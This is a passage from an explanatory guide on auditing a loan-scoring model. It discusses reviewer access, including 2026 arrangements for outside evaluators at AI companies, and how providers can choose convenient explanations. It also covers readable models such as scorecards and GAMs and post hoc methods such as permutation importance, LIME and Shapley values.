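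These positions are compatible, because a necessary level of access may still be insufficient. Which position matters more depends on the claim the reviewer has to support. In the original loan model, which uses only the broker's name, a reviewer can prove the fault by resubmitting one application. Certifying that no comparable fault remains requires more than outputs, and even access to the weights may not be enough.

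### Cost, security and trade secrets

Suppliers may refuse deeper access because leaked weights could expose their trade secrets and help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that suppliers can reduce it to roughly that of common existing practices. A supplier can offer an interface that runs the reviewer's analyses on the model without letting anyone copy the weights. It can also give the reviewer a mock model and mock data for developing an analysis, then run the finished analysis on the real ones. A reviewer who needs unrestricted access can work in a secure room on the supplier's premises, much as nuclear inspectors visit the sites they inspect. Contracts can add confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules, which are normal in financial auditing.

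These measures have gaps. Some intermediate results could let a reviewer reconstruct the parameters, so Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. They also say that how to design interfaces that are both flexible and secure is an open research question. However, they note that employees may leak more to competitors than auditors do, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

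Casper and colleagues say less about cost, noting only that other industries pay to have auditors on site. Deeper access can save work, though. A reviewer who can only query the model needs 21 queries per applicant to estimate how the score responds to each of 20 features, one for the original application and one for each changed feature. Gradients give comparable estimates after one forward and one backward pass through a neural network. The saving is trivial for the loan model but large for a network with thousands of inputs. Documentation can save much more work, since developers may spend weeks or months finding fine-tuning settings that an outsider would otherwise have to rediscover.

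### What outside assessors of AI companies received in 2026

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, publicly known outside audits of the leading models had mostly used black-box access. That changed considerably in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The access included raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

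For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June, METR again had access to raw chains of thought, but worked under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

In September 2026 Apollo Research, another evaluator, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. Some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses the model internally, and many depend on the controls around it. Apollo therefore wanted outside assessors to have the same access as employees.

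Anthropic went furthest in that direction. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require redactions.

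METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) gave METR's main conclusions about risk in full, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust, although they cannot check the redacted evidence.

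OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the announcement, assessors can receive model checkpoints (saved versions from training), source code, training data and discussions with engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. The actual terms are narrower than that list suggests:

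- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it formally or they establish it independently.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It cannot publish results about internal-only models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes this access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

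Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). According to Von Arx, only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

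The information a company most wants to protect may also be what an assessor needs to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of past dealings who said this overlap had caused arguments and redactions. The article also reports experts' concern that the companies choose their own evaluators.

A loan-scoring system needs nothing on this scale, but a reviewer should settle the same points before starting: how long the access lasts, which engineers will answer questions, and who can remove material from the report. Most importantly, the reviewer should have the right to state what the supplier withheld, because readers could otherwise mistake missing evidence for a finding of no problems.

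### When the provider and the reviewer want different things

Unlike the other three assessors, Goodfire will have its interpretability researchers analyse model internals mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who want to find faults and fix them. OpenAI has less reason to help with a critical public report, which could harm the company.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a context cooperative if everyone involved has the same interests, as in debugging, and adversarial if their interests conflict. Its standard example of an adversarial context is a bank that must explain a refusal to an applicant who may challenge it. The same product can be used in both contexts. The lender's engineers want the real cause when they compute attributions to debug the loan model, but the lender has a motive to prefer reasons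 that nobody can contest when it explains a refusal to the broker's customer. A supplier whose payment depends on passing the review has a similar motive, however friendly the relationship. To tell which context applies, a reviewer can ask what the provider would lose if the review found a fault.

Bordt and colleagues argue that local post hoc explanations fail when interests conflict. The law's aims, such as letting applicants contest a refusal, depend on true explanations, but a complicated model has no unique measure of how much each feature contributed. Every method rests on assumptions, and different reasonable assumptions give different answers. The provider chooses the method, its settings and often the data to compare the applicant with. It also builds the model, and the exact shape of the boundary between approval and refusal affects the explanations. The provider can therefore select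 a convenient explanation without saying anything false.

Shapley attributions depend on the choice of comparison data. Suppose a new version of the loan model starts every applicant at 0.05, adds 0.30 for the suspect broker's name, and adds 0.25 if debts exceed half of income. An applicant who meets both conditions gets a score of 0.60. Shapley attributions split the gap between that score and a comparison group's average score among the features. In an additive model like this one, each feature receives its own effect minus its average effect in the group.

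If the group is all applicants, of whom 10 per cent used this broker and 20 per cent have such debts, the broker receives 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27 and the debts receive 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, so the broker is the main reason. But the supplier could use only this broker's customers, arguing that it is fairer to compare like with like. If 20 per cent of them also have such debts, the debts still receive 0.20, but the broker receives 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, which leaves debts as the only reason in the explanation. Both calculations are correct, but a reviewer who received only the second would see no sign of the broker's effect.

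Providers can also manipulate post hoc explanations outright, as researchers have repeatedly pointed out.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that testing the explanations solves this. An examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would typically do better to test the decisions directly. They conclude that anyone unwilling to leave the provider any discretion should forbid black-box models and require inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

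The argument is convincing for explanations that the supplier computes and hands over, but less so when the reviewer has access to the model. In the example, the reviewer can resubmit the application with another broker's name and see the score fall from 0.60 to 0.30, whatever explanation the supplier gives. The reviewer needs access to scores for this, because the product declines the application in both cases. This supports the advice to test directly. But if the model has 20 interacting features instead of two, the reviewer has to decide which changes to try first, and attributions are a reasonable guide.

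*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context*, a white paper published in January 2025 by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), makes a similar distinction. BSI considers explanation methods beneficial for discovering knowledge in research and for improving models in industry. It calls their secure and reliable use in assessment procedures and digital consumer protection "questionable" because of problems with post hoc explanations. The paper is partly intended to warn experts on the committees working out how to apply the EU AI Act. BSI does not prohibit using these methods in assessments, but a supplier should not expect an assessor to accept its attributions without further evidence.

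The reviewer should therefore choose the cases and settings and compute the explanations whenever an unfavourable result could hurt the supplier. For the loan product, the reviewer could draw refused applications at random from each broker's customers and write down the method and comparison group before seeing any results. The reviewer's own choice of settings can also affect the results, so it is sensible to use more than one reasonable comparison group and report any important difference, such as a value for the broker of 0.27 with one group and 0 with another. If the supplier will not release the model, the supplier can run the reviewer's code on the reviewer's cases, and the reviewer can check some of the results with separate queries. If the supplier offers only its own explanations, the reviewer should record them as the supplier's claims.

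## Review a model that can be read directly

A supplier who sells an inherently interpretable model can hand over the model itself instead of explanations of it. The reviewer then reads the rule that produces the scores, and the supplier doesn't have to choose a comparison group or settings for an explanation. For tabular data such as loan records, the usual interpretable models are scorecards, logistic regression, small decision trees and generalised additive models.

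### Scorecards and logistic regression

Logistic regression adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability. The total is in log-odds. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, so a risk of 0.20 means odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Suppose the supplier replaces the broker model with this one:

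log-odds of default = −3.0 + 1.2 (if the applicant has missed a payment) + 0.8 (if the applicant has high debt)

The risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), which gives four possible scores.

| Applicant | Log-odds | Risk | Decision at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3.0 | 0.05 | Approve |
| High debt only | −2.2 | 0.10 | Approve |
| Missed payment only | −1.8 | 0.14 | Approve |
| Both | −1.0 | 0.27 | Decline |

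A missed payment multiplies the odds by e^1.2, or about 3.3, whatever the applicant's debts. But it raises the risk by 9 percentage points for an applicant without high debt and by 17 for one with high debt, so a letter that quoted a single increase would be wrong for some people.

A scorecard is the same kind of model with whole-number points. Dividing the weights above by 0.4 gives 3 points for a missed payment and 2 for high debt, and the product declines anyone with 5 points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a five-line scorecard for the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. A score of 0 corresponds to a risk of 26.9 per cent, 1 to 50.0 per cent and 2 to 73.1 per cent, so each point adds 1 to the log-odds. An algorithm chose those points from data. Rudin warns that rounding logistic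 regression weights instead tends to produce a less accurate model.

The reviewer should compare the sign of each weight with what lending experts would expect. For example, a weight of −1.2 for a missed payment would cut an applicant's predicted risk from 0.05 to about 0.015, which is implausible. A programmer may have used 1 to mean "no missed payments", or the lender may have approved people with missed payments only if they had a guarantor, so the ones in its records repaid unusually well. The reviewer has to look at the data to find the cause.

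The size of a weight needs more careful reading than its sign, because the size depends on the feature's units. An income difference of €50,000 changes the log-odds by 1 even when the weight is only −0.00002 per euro.

### Trees and rule lists

A decision tree for the same product could test for missed payments, then for debts, and end in the four scores above. The reviewer can check every ending. A rule list is a tree in which each rule either settles the case or passes it to the next rule. Rudin's example predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score with more than 130 inputs that is used in US courts.

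CORELS, the algorithm that produced this list, searches for the rule list with the lowest sum of its error rate on the training data and a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Older tree algorithms add one question at a time without searching for the best whole tree, and according to Rudin they may use 200 conditions where five would be enough. A reviewer who receives an unreadable tree should therefore ask whether the supplier has tried a better algorithm.

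As a decision tree gets deeper, it quickly becomes too large to read as a whole. A tree of yes-or-no questions has up to 8 endings if it is three questions deep and up to 1,024 if it is ten deep. But one applicant's path through the larger tree is at most ten questions long, so a reviewer can still find the reason for a single refusal.

### Curves, and what a jump in one may mean

A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each feature a curve instead of a single weight:

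log-odds = baseline + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(age of the applicant's oldest account) + …

To score an applicant by hand, the reviewer reads the height of each curve at the applicant's value and adds the heights to the baseline. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Some GAMs also include terms for pairs of features, which engineers can draw as heat maps.

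The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used modern GAM. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that takes the features in turn and builds each curve from many small decision trees, each using only one feature. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that the resulting contributions to a prediction are exact. They are the numbers the model added up, whereas a post hoc attribution for a neural network may be only an estimate.

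Curves can expose faults in the data. When Chang and colleagues trained an EBM to predict deaths in intensive care, one curve dropped sharply at 332. The feature measured how well a patient's lungs passed oxygen into the blood. Staff usually did not measure it in healthier patients, and somebody had filled the gaps with the average, 332. If an engineer at the lender filled in missing incomes with the average, the reviewer could see a similar spike or dip at one oddly precise figure.

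The risk curve for blood pressure in the same model dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Doctors step up treatment at these thresholds, so patients just above one of them did better than patients just below. In the talk slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) gives the general rule that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects.

The fitting method affects what a reviewer sees, though. A GAM made of smooth curves missed the drop at 332 and distorted the risk from 300 to 600. EBMs can make the opposite error. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the EBM still produced a jump at 225. A jump is therefore a reason to check the records around that value to find out whether it is a fault.

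### The pneumonia model

The best-known fault that people found by reading a model concerned pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5.)

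The project also tested a system that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read it, and one of its rules gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the model was supposed to help decide which patients to admit, so a hospital that followed it could have sent people with asthma home without the care that had lowered their risk.

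The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as one negative weight that anybody could find and change.

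A test score would have missed this for the same reason that it missed the loan model's reliance on the broker. The asthma patients in the held-back data had also received the extra care, so a model that treated asthma as protective predicted their outcomes correctly. Correcting the model would probably have lowered its score slightly. A test that revealed the error would have required data on asthma patients who had not received the extra care, and withholding care to create such data would have been unethical.

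Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with pairwise terms on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a black-box method that averages many trees. The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with two patterns that the original project had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause and advised investigating before anyone edited those terms.

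An engineer can repair such a model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it. Deleting the feature and retraining is riskier, because a related feature such as wheezing may take over part of the pattern. Whether the term is a fault depends on the use, so a reviewer needs to know what decision the score supports before judging the curve. In his slides, Caruana describes the unedited model as correct for an insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under normal care, but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

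### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should build readable models instead of explaining black boxes with a second model that imitates the first. The imitation cannot be completely faithful, because then it could replace the original. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it misrepresents the original in the other 10 per cent of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

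Even close agreement does not show that the two models use the same features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a model that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model matched the scores accurately but misrepresented how COMPAS produced them.

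Rudin also argues that a judge who wants to combine a risk score with other facts needs to know what the score already includes. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. She adds that complicated models need more data entry. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of answers, a form with 130 questions has about a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one error, compared with 2 per cent for a form with two questions.

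Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A reviewer can apply the weaker proposal without waiting for a law by asking the supplier to test a scorecard and an explainable boosting machine (EBM) on the same held-back loans as the black box.

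The argument about faithfulness is strong against imitation models but weaker against direct experiments, such as resubmitting an application with another broker's name, because these involve no second model. The case for avoiding black boxes altogether therefore depends heavily on how accurate readable models are in comparison.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well, and a large and varied set of good models probably includes a readable one. Rudin presents this as a plausible theory, not a proof. One piece of evidence is a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box for predicting defaults and then explain it. Readable models did as well as the black boxes, and one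 won a prize.

Later comparisons on tabular data partly agree. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. On ten datasets, Chang and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.866 for both EBMs and boosted trees that could combine features. An EBM can still do worse on a particular task. On one of the intensive-care datasets, its AUC was 0.834, compared with 0.860 for a random forest.

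The strongest competitors are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. They make predictions for a new table from its labelled examples, without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard of TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. The leaderboard ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91 per cent (*TabPFN-3*, 2026).

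| Method | Elo | How far the best method's error fell below this one's, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model, first place) | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost, tuned (boosted trees) | 1,336 | 18% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 35% |

By these ratings, an EBM should beat XGBoost on about one dataset in three and the leading model on fewer than one in fifty. The last column is more useful to a reviewer because an Elo rating counts wins but ignores their size. An EBM performs slightly worse than the boosted trees that many companies use, but considerably worse than the best model available. A particular product may still face no trade-off between interpretability and performance, but the general claim that there is none for tabular data was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now.

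The lender should therefore measure the gap on its own loans and decide how much it matters. It should also try more than one readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not help predict which method would do best on it.

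A readable model is harder even to define for images, because a weight for each pixel would mean nothing to a person. Rudin describes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, for example a bird's head with the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from, though that evidence dates from around 2019. A person can read only the last step, because an ordinary neural network computes the similarities.

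Whether a readable model can handle text depends on the task. A logistic regression on word counts can sort complaints by topic, and a reviewer can read its weights as a list of words. But no readable model can write the lender's refusal letters as well as a large language model. A compromise is to turn text into named features and train a readable model on them, though the step that produces the features then needs its own review. Caruana and colleagues did something like this in a second study, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days and whose features included summaries of doctors' notes. Their GAM had an AUC of 0.783, about the same as the best black box they tried.

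### How a readable model can mislead its reader

Correlated features are the most common reason people misread a model's weights. Suppose the loan model has two features, high debt and high monthly repayments, that nearly always occur together. Training might give them weights of 0.8 and 0, or 0.4 and 0.4, or 2.0 and −1.2. All three versions give an applicant with both features and no missed payment a risk of 0.10. But a reader would conclude from the first version that repayments don't matter, and from the third that high repayments make an applicant safer.

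The versions also treat unusual applicants differently. An applicant with high debt but ordinary repayments scores 0.10 in the first version but 0.27 in the third, where that score leads to a refusal. Before interpreting any weights, the reviewer should check which features are correlated. The reviewer should then interpret the weights of those features together and look at the scores of applicants who have one feature without the other.

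A model that can be read directly can still hide discrimination. Chang and colleagues trained several generalized additive models (GAMs) on the COMPAS data and got similar accuracy from all of them, but race appeared to have almost no effect in one and a strong effect in another. The first used a method that favours a few informative features, which can shift the effect of race onto correlated features such as zip code. A flat curve for race therefore doesn't prove that a model is fair, just as leaving race out doesn't, and the reviewer still needs statistics for each group.

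A model can also have a readable form but be too big to read. The hospital readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues presented it by showing the six largest terms for each of three patients. That is a local explanation, though it is exact for the terms it includes.

Even a perfectly clear model can be wrong. The original loan model, which uses only the broker's name, fits on one line, and a reader who knew nothing about lending might accept it. As Leblanc writes, interpretability "yields clarity, not a guarantee". Trials with users are needed to find out whether people do find more faults in readable models.

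### What reading can establish

The reviewer should check that the model the supplier hands over is the one the product runs before relying on it. This is easy with a readable model. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) used the saved data and preparation steps for a small linear model to reproduce its formula in a spreadsheet. For the loan product, the reviewer can calculate a few dozen scores by hand and compare them with the product's.

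The reviewer can then make claims about every possible applicant. In the two-feature model, no one can score above 0.27. A missed payment raises the risk for everyone, including people unlike anyone in the lender's records, and the broker's name affects no one's score. No number of explanations of individual outputs can support claims like these, because the next applicant might be an exception.

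These claims cover only what the reviewer has read, so the reviewer also has to read the code that prepares the features. If that code counted debts as "high" above 50 per cent of income for most applicants but above 30 per cent for one broker's customers, the broker would affect scores without appearing in the model's formula.

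## Explain the outputs of a model that cannot be read

If the lender finds that every readable model loses too much accuracy, the reviewer has to study an opaque one by changing its inputs and observing its outputs. Suppose the supplier delivers a neural network. We keep the arithmetic short by giving it only two yes-or-no features and four possible scores.

| Applicant | Risk | Decision at 0.20 |
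|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.05 | Approve |
| Missed payment only | 0.15 | Approve |
| High debt only | 0.10 | Approve |
| Both | 0.40 | Decline |

A real network would take dozens of features, so nobody could list its scores like this. Here the list lets the reader check what each method reports. A missed payment alone adds 0.10 to the risk and high debt alone adds 0.05, but together they add 0.35. The remaining 0.20 comes from the combination, so any method that gives each feature its own number has to allocate it somehow.

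The methods also answer different questions. Zhong lists "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to" questions, as well as questions about global patterns, and a reviewer should settle on one of these before choosing software. According to *Rule of Thumb* (2026), the first technique practitioners use on a black-box model is often SHAP, a family of techniques based on Shapley values. In credit research, for example, *CredWise* (2026) applies SHAP both to single applicants and to a whole credit-risk model. The best figures on usage come from a 2024 survey of UK financial institutions, in which feature importance and SHAP were the most widely used methods. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) cite the survey in *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial supervisors, and name LIME and counterfactual explanations as the other main post hoc techniques.

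### Permutation importance and partial dependence

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one feature stops carrying information. It is a global method with four steps:

1. Score the model on the held-back loans, using accuracy or another measure.
2. Shuffle one feature's column, so that each applicant gets somebody else's value, and leave the other columns alone.
3. Score the model again. The loss in performance is the feature's importance.
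4. Repeat the shuffle several times, average the results, and go on to the next feature.

The reviewer chooses the data, the performance measure and how many times to shuffle each feature. Repeated shuffling also shows how much the result varies by chance, according to *Permutation feature importance* in the guide to the Python library scikit-learn. The guide recommends checking the model's accuracy first, because a feature that hardly matters to a bad model may be very important to a good one.

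Suppose that the lender's data contain equal numbers of all four kinds of applicant, and that applicants default exactly as often as the network predicts. Shuffling the missed payments gives half of the applicants the wrong value. The wrong value shifts the score by 0.10 for people without high debt and by 0.30 for people with it. This raises the average squared error by half of the average of 0.10² and 0.30², or 0.025. The same calculation for high debt gives 0.016. The network therefore relies more on missed payments than on high debt, but these numbers don't show whether a missed payment raises or lowers the risk, or that the two features interact.

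The method works well for finding spurious features. In the original loan model, which used only the broker's name, shuffling the names would cut accuracy from 91.5 per cent to about 81.6 per cent, and shuffling anything else would change nothing. A reviewer would see from this that the model did not use applicants' finances.

Permutation importance measures how much one trained model relies on a feature, not how informative the feature is. Fisher (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, points out that a feature can be important to one accurate model and unimportant to another, and proposes reporting the range of importance across all accurate models of a given type. If the supplier retrains the network, the reviewer should compute the importances again, even if accuracy has not changed.

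Partial dependence shows how the average score changes with a feature. The reviewer gives everybody in the data the same value of that feature, averages the model's scores, and repeats this for other values:

PD(v) = average of f(feature set to v, everything else unchanged) over all applicants

If nobody had a missed payment, the average score would be (0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.075. If everybody had one, it would be (0.15 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.275. A missed payment therefore raises the average score by 0.20, and high debt raises it by 0.15. These figures depend on the population as well as the network. If only 10 per cent of applicants had high debt, the effect of a missed payment would fall to 0.12 for the same network.

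An average also hides how features combine. A reviewer can avoid this by drawing a separate line for each applicant, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call an individual conditional expectation plot. The line rises from 0.05 to 0.15 for people without high debt and from 0.10 to 0.40 for people with high debt. The difference in slope shows that the features interact.

Both methods can create applicants who could not exist. Shuffling incomes may pair an income of €15,000 with loan repayments of €20,000 a year. The network's training data contained nobody like this, so its score is close to arbitrary, but that score still counts towards the result. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes unrestricted shuffling as flawed for this reason and proposes replacements that reduce or eliminate the problem.

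Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots are an established alternative to partial dependence plots. The reviewer divides the feature's range into short intervals, moves each applicant's value only to the two ends of its own interval, averages the changes in score within each interval, and adds up the averages. ALE plots avoid the extrapolation that can make partial dependence unreliable when features are highly correlated, according to *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016), which introduced them. They also require fewer scores. For 1,000 loans and a plot with 50 points, ALE needs 2,000 scores and partial dependence needs 50,000.

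### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) asks which simple model best imitates the opaque one near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Represent the case as a list of components that can be present or absent, such as the words in a text or, here, the applicant's two problems.
2. Make N altered copies by removing components at random, and obtain the opaque model's score f(z) for each copy z.
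3. Give each copy a weight, π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a chosen width.
4. Fit a linear model g with at most K components, by minimising the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies.

The weights in the linear model are the explanation. In one test with N = 5,000, explaining a prediction took under three seconds for a large random forest. Explaining an image network's prediction took about ten minutes.

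The width σ strongly affects the explanation. Suppose LIME makes equal numbers of copies with both problems, only the missed payment, only high debt, and neither. If every copy counts equally, the linear model gives 0.20 to the missed payment and 0.15 to high debt. With σ at about 0.85, a copy with one problem removed counts a quarter as much as the original and a copy with both removed counts a sixteenth, so the results are 0.26 and 0.21. As σ shrinks, they approach 0.30 and 0.25, which are the drops in score from removing one problem and keeping the other. Each pair of results describes a neighbourhood of a different size, so none is the correct answer.

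With σ at 0.85, the linear model predicts 0.39 for the declined applicant, close to the true 0.40. For an applicant with neither problem it predicts −0.08, which is impossible for a risk. A reviewer should never apply one person's explanation to somebody else, because it may be useless for them even if it was good enough for the first person. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the software can estimate how well the linear model fits the copies, and a reviewer should ask for that estimate along with the explanation.

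LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from those about atheism, and it got 94 per cent of the held-out messages right. LIME showed that one of its predictions depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

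LIME cannot explain a prediction by anything outside its list of components. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". Removing patches of the picture will not explain that label, because the tone is in all of them. LIME also relies on random copies, and Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) warn in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* that methods based on sampling may give different explanations for identical inputs. A reviewer can run LIME several times and discard any ranking that changes between runs.

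### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among the members. To divide the gap between an applicant's score and a reference score, the software reveals the applicant's features one at a time, records how the score changes at each step, and averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = sum over all sets S of the other features of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

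Here φᵢ is the credit for feature i, n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in the set S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have the applicant's values. With two features there are two orders, and each has a weight of one half.

Take an applicant with neither problem as the reference, or baseline. For the declined applicant, the calculation is:

| | Missed payment added first | High debt added first | Average |
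|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.20 |
| High debt | 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.15 |

The credits add up to 0.35, the gap between 0.40 and 0.05. Each feature receives its separate effect plus half of the 0.20 that comes from the combination.

The reference can also be a population. Suppose the two problems are independent and each is present in half of the people. The average score is then 0.175. Among people with a missed payment it is (0.15 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.275, and among people with high debt it is (0.10 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.25.

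| | Missed payment added first | High debt added first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.275 − 0.175 = 0.10 | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.125 |
| High debt | 0.40 − 0.275 = 0.125 | 0.25 − 0.175 = 0.075 | 0.10 |

Now the credits add up to 0.225, the gap between 0.40 and the average of 0.175. The first calculation explains why the applicant scores worse than somebody with no problems, and the second explains why they score worse than average.

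An exact calculation needs at least one score for every subset of features, and twenty features have about a million subsets, so most software uses a faster method. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and showed that a LIME-style regression gives Shapley values if it weights the copies in a particular way. The weights force the linear model to match the score exactly at both the reference and the applicant. TreeSHAP is a faster algorithm, but it works only for models built from decision trees. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses TreeSHAP and, as a sensible precaution, resamples the test data 500 times and flags explanations if the ranking of features is unstable.

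Lundberg and Lee also proved that only one way of dividing a score has three properties: the credits add up to the score, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. These properties apply only after somebody has chosen v(S), and both tables above satisfy them. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the many possible choices make the uniqueness result meaningless in practice. People often read too much into the result. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026), for instance, says that the properties "ensure the fairness and reliability" of SHAP's interpretability.

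### Choosing the reference for a refusal

A refused applicant usually wants to know why the lender approved other people, so the natural reference is an approved applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses this reference to find the reasons to list in US refusal notices. But the loan network approves three kinds of applicant, and using each kind as the reference produces a different explanation.

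| Approved applicant used as the reference | Credit to missed payment | Credit to high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Missed payment only | 0 | 0.25 |
| High debt only | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average of the three | 0.17 | 0.13 |

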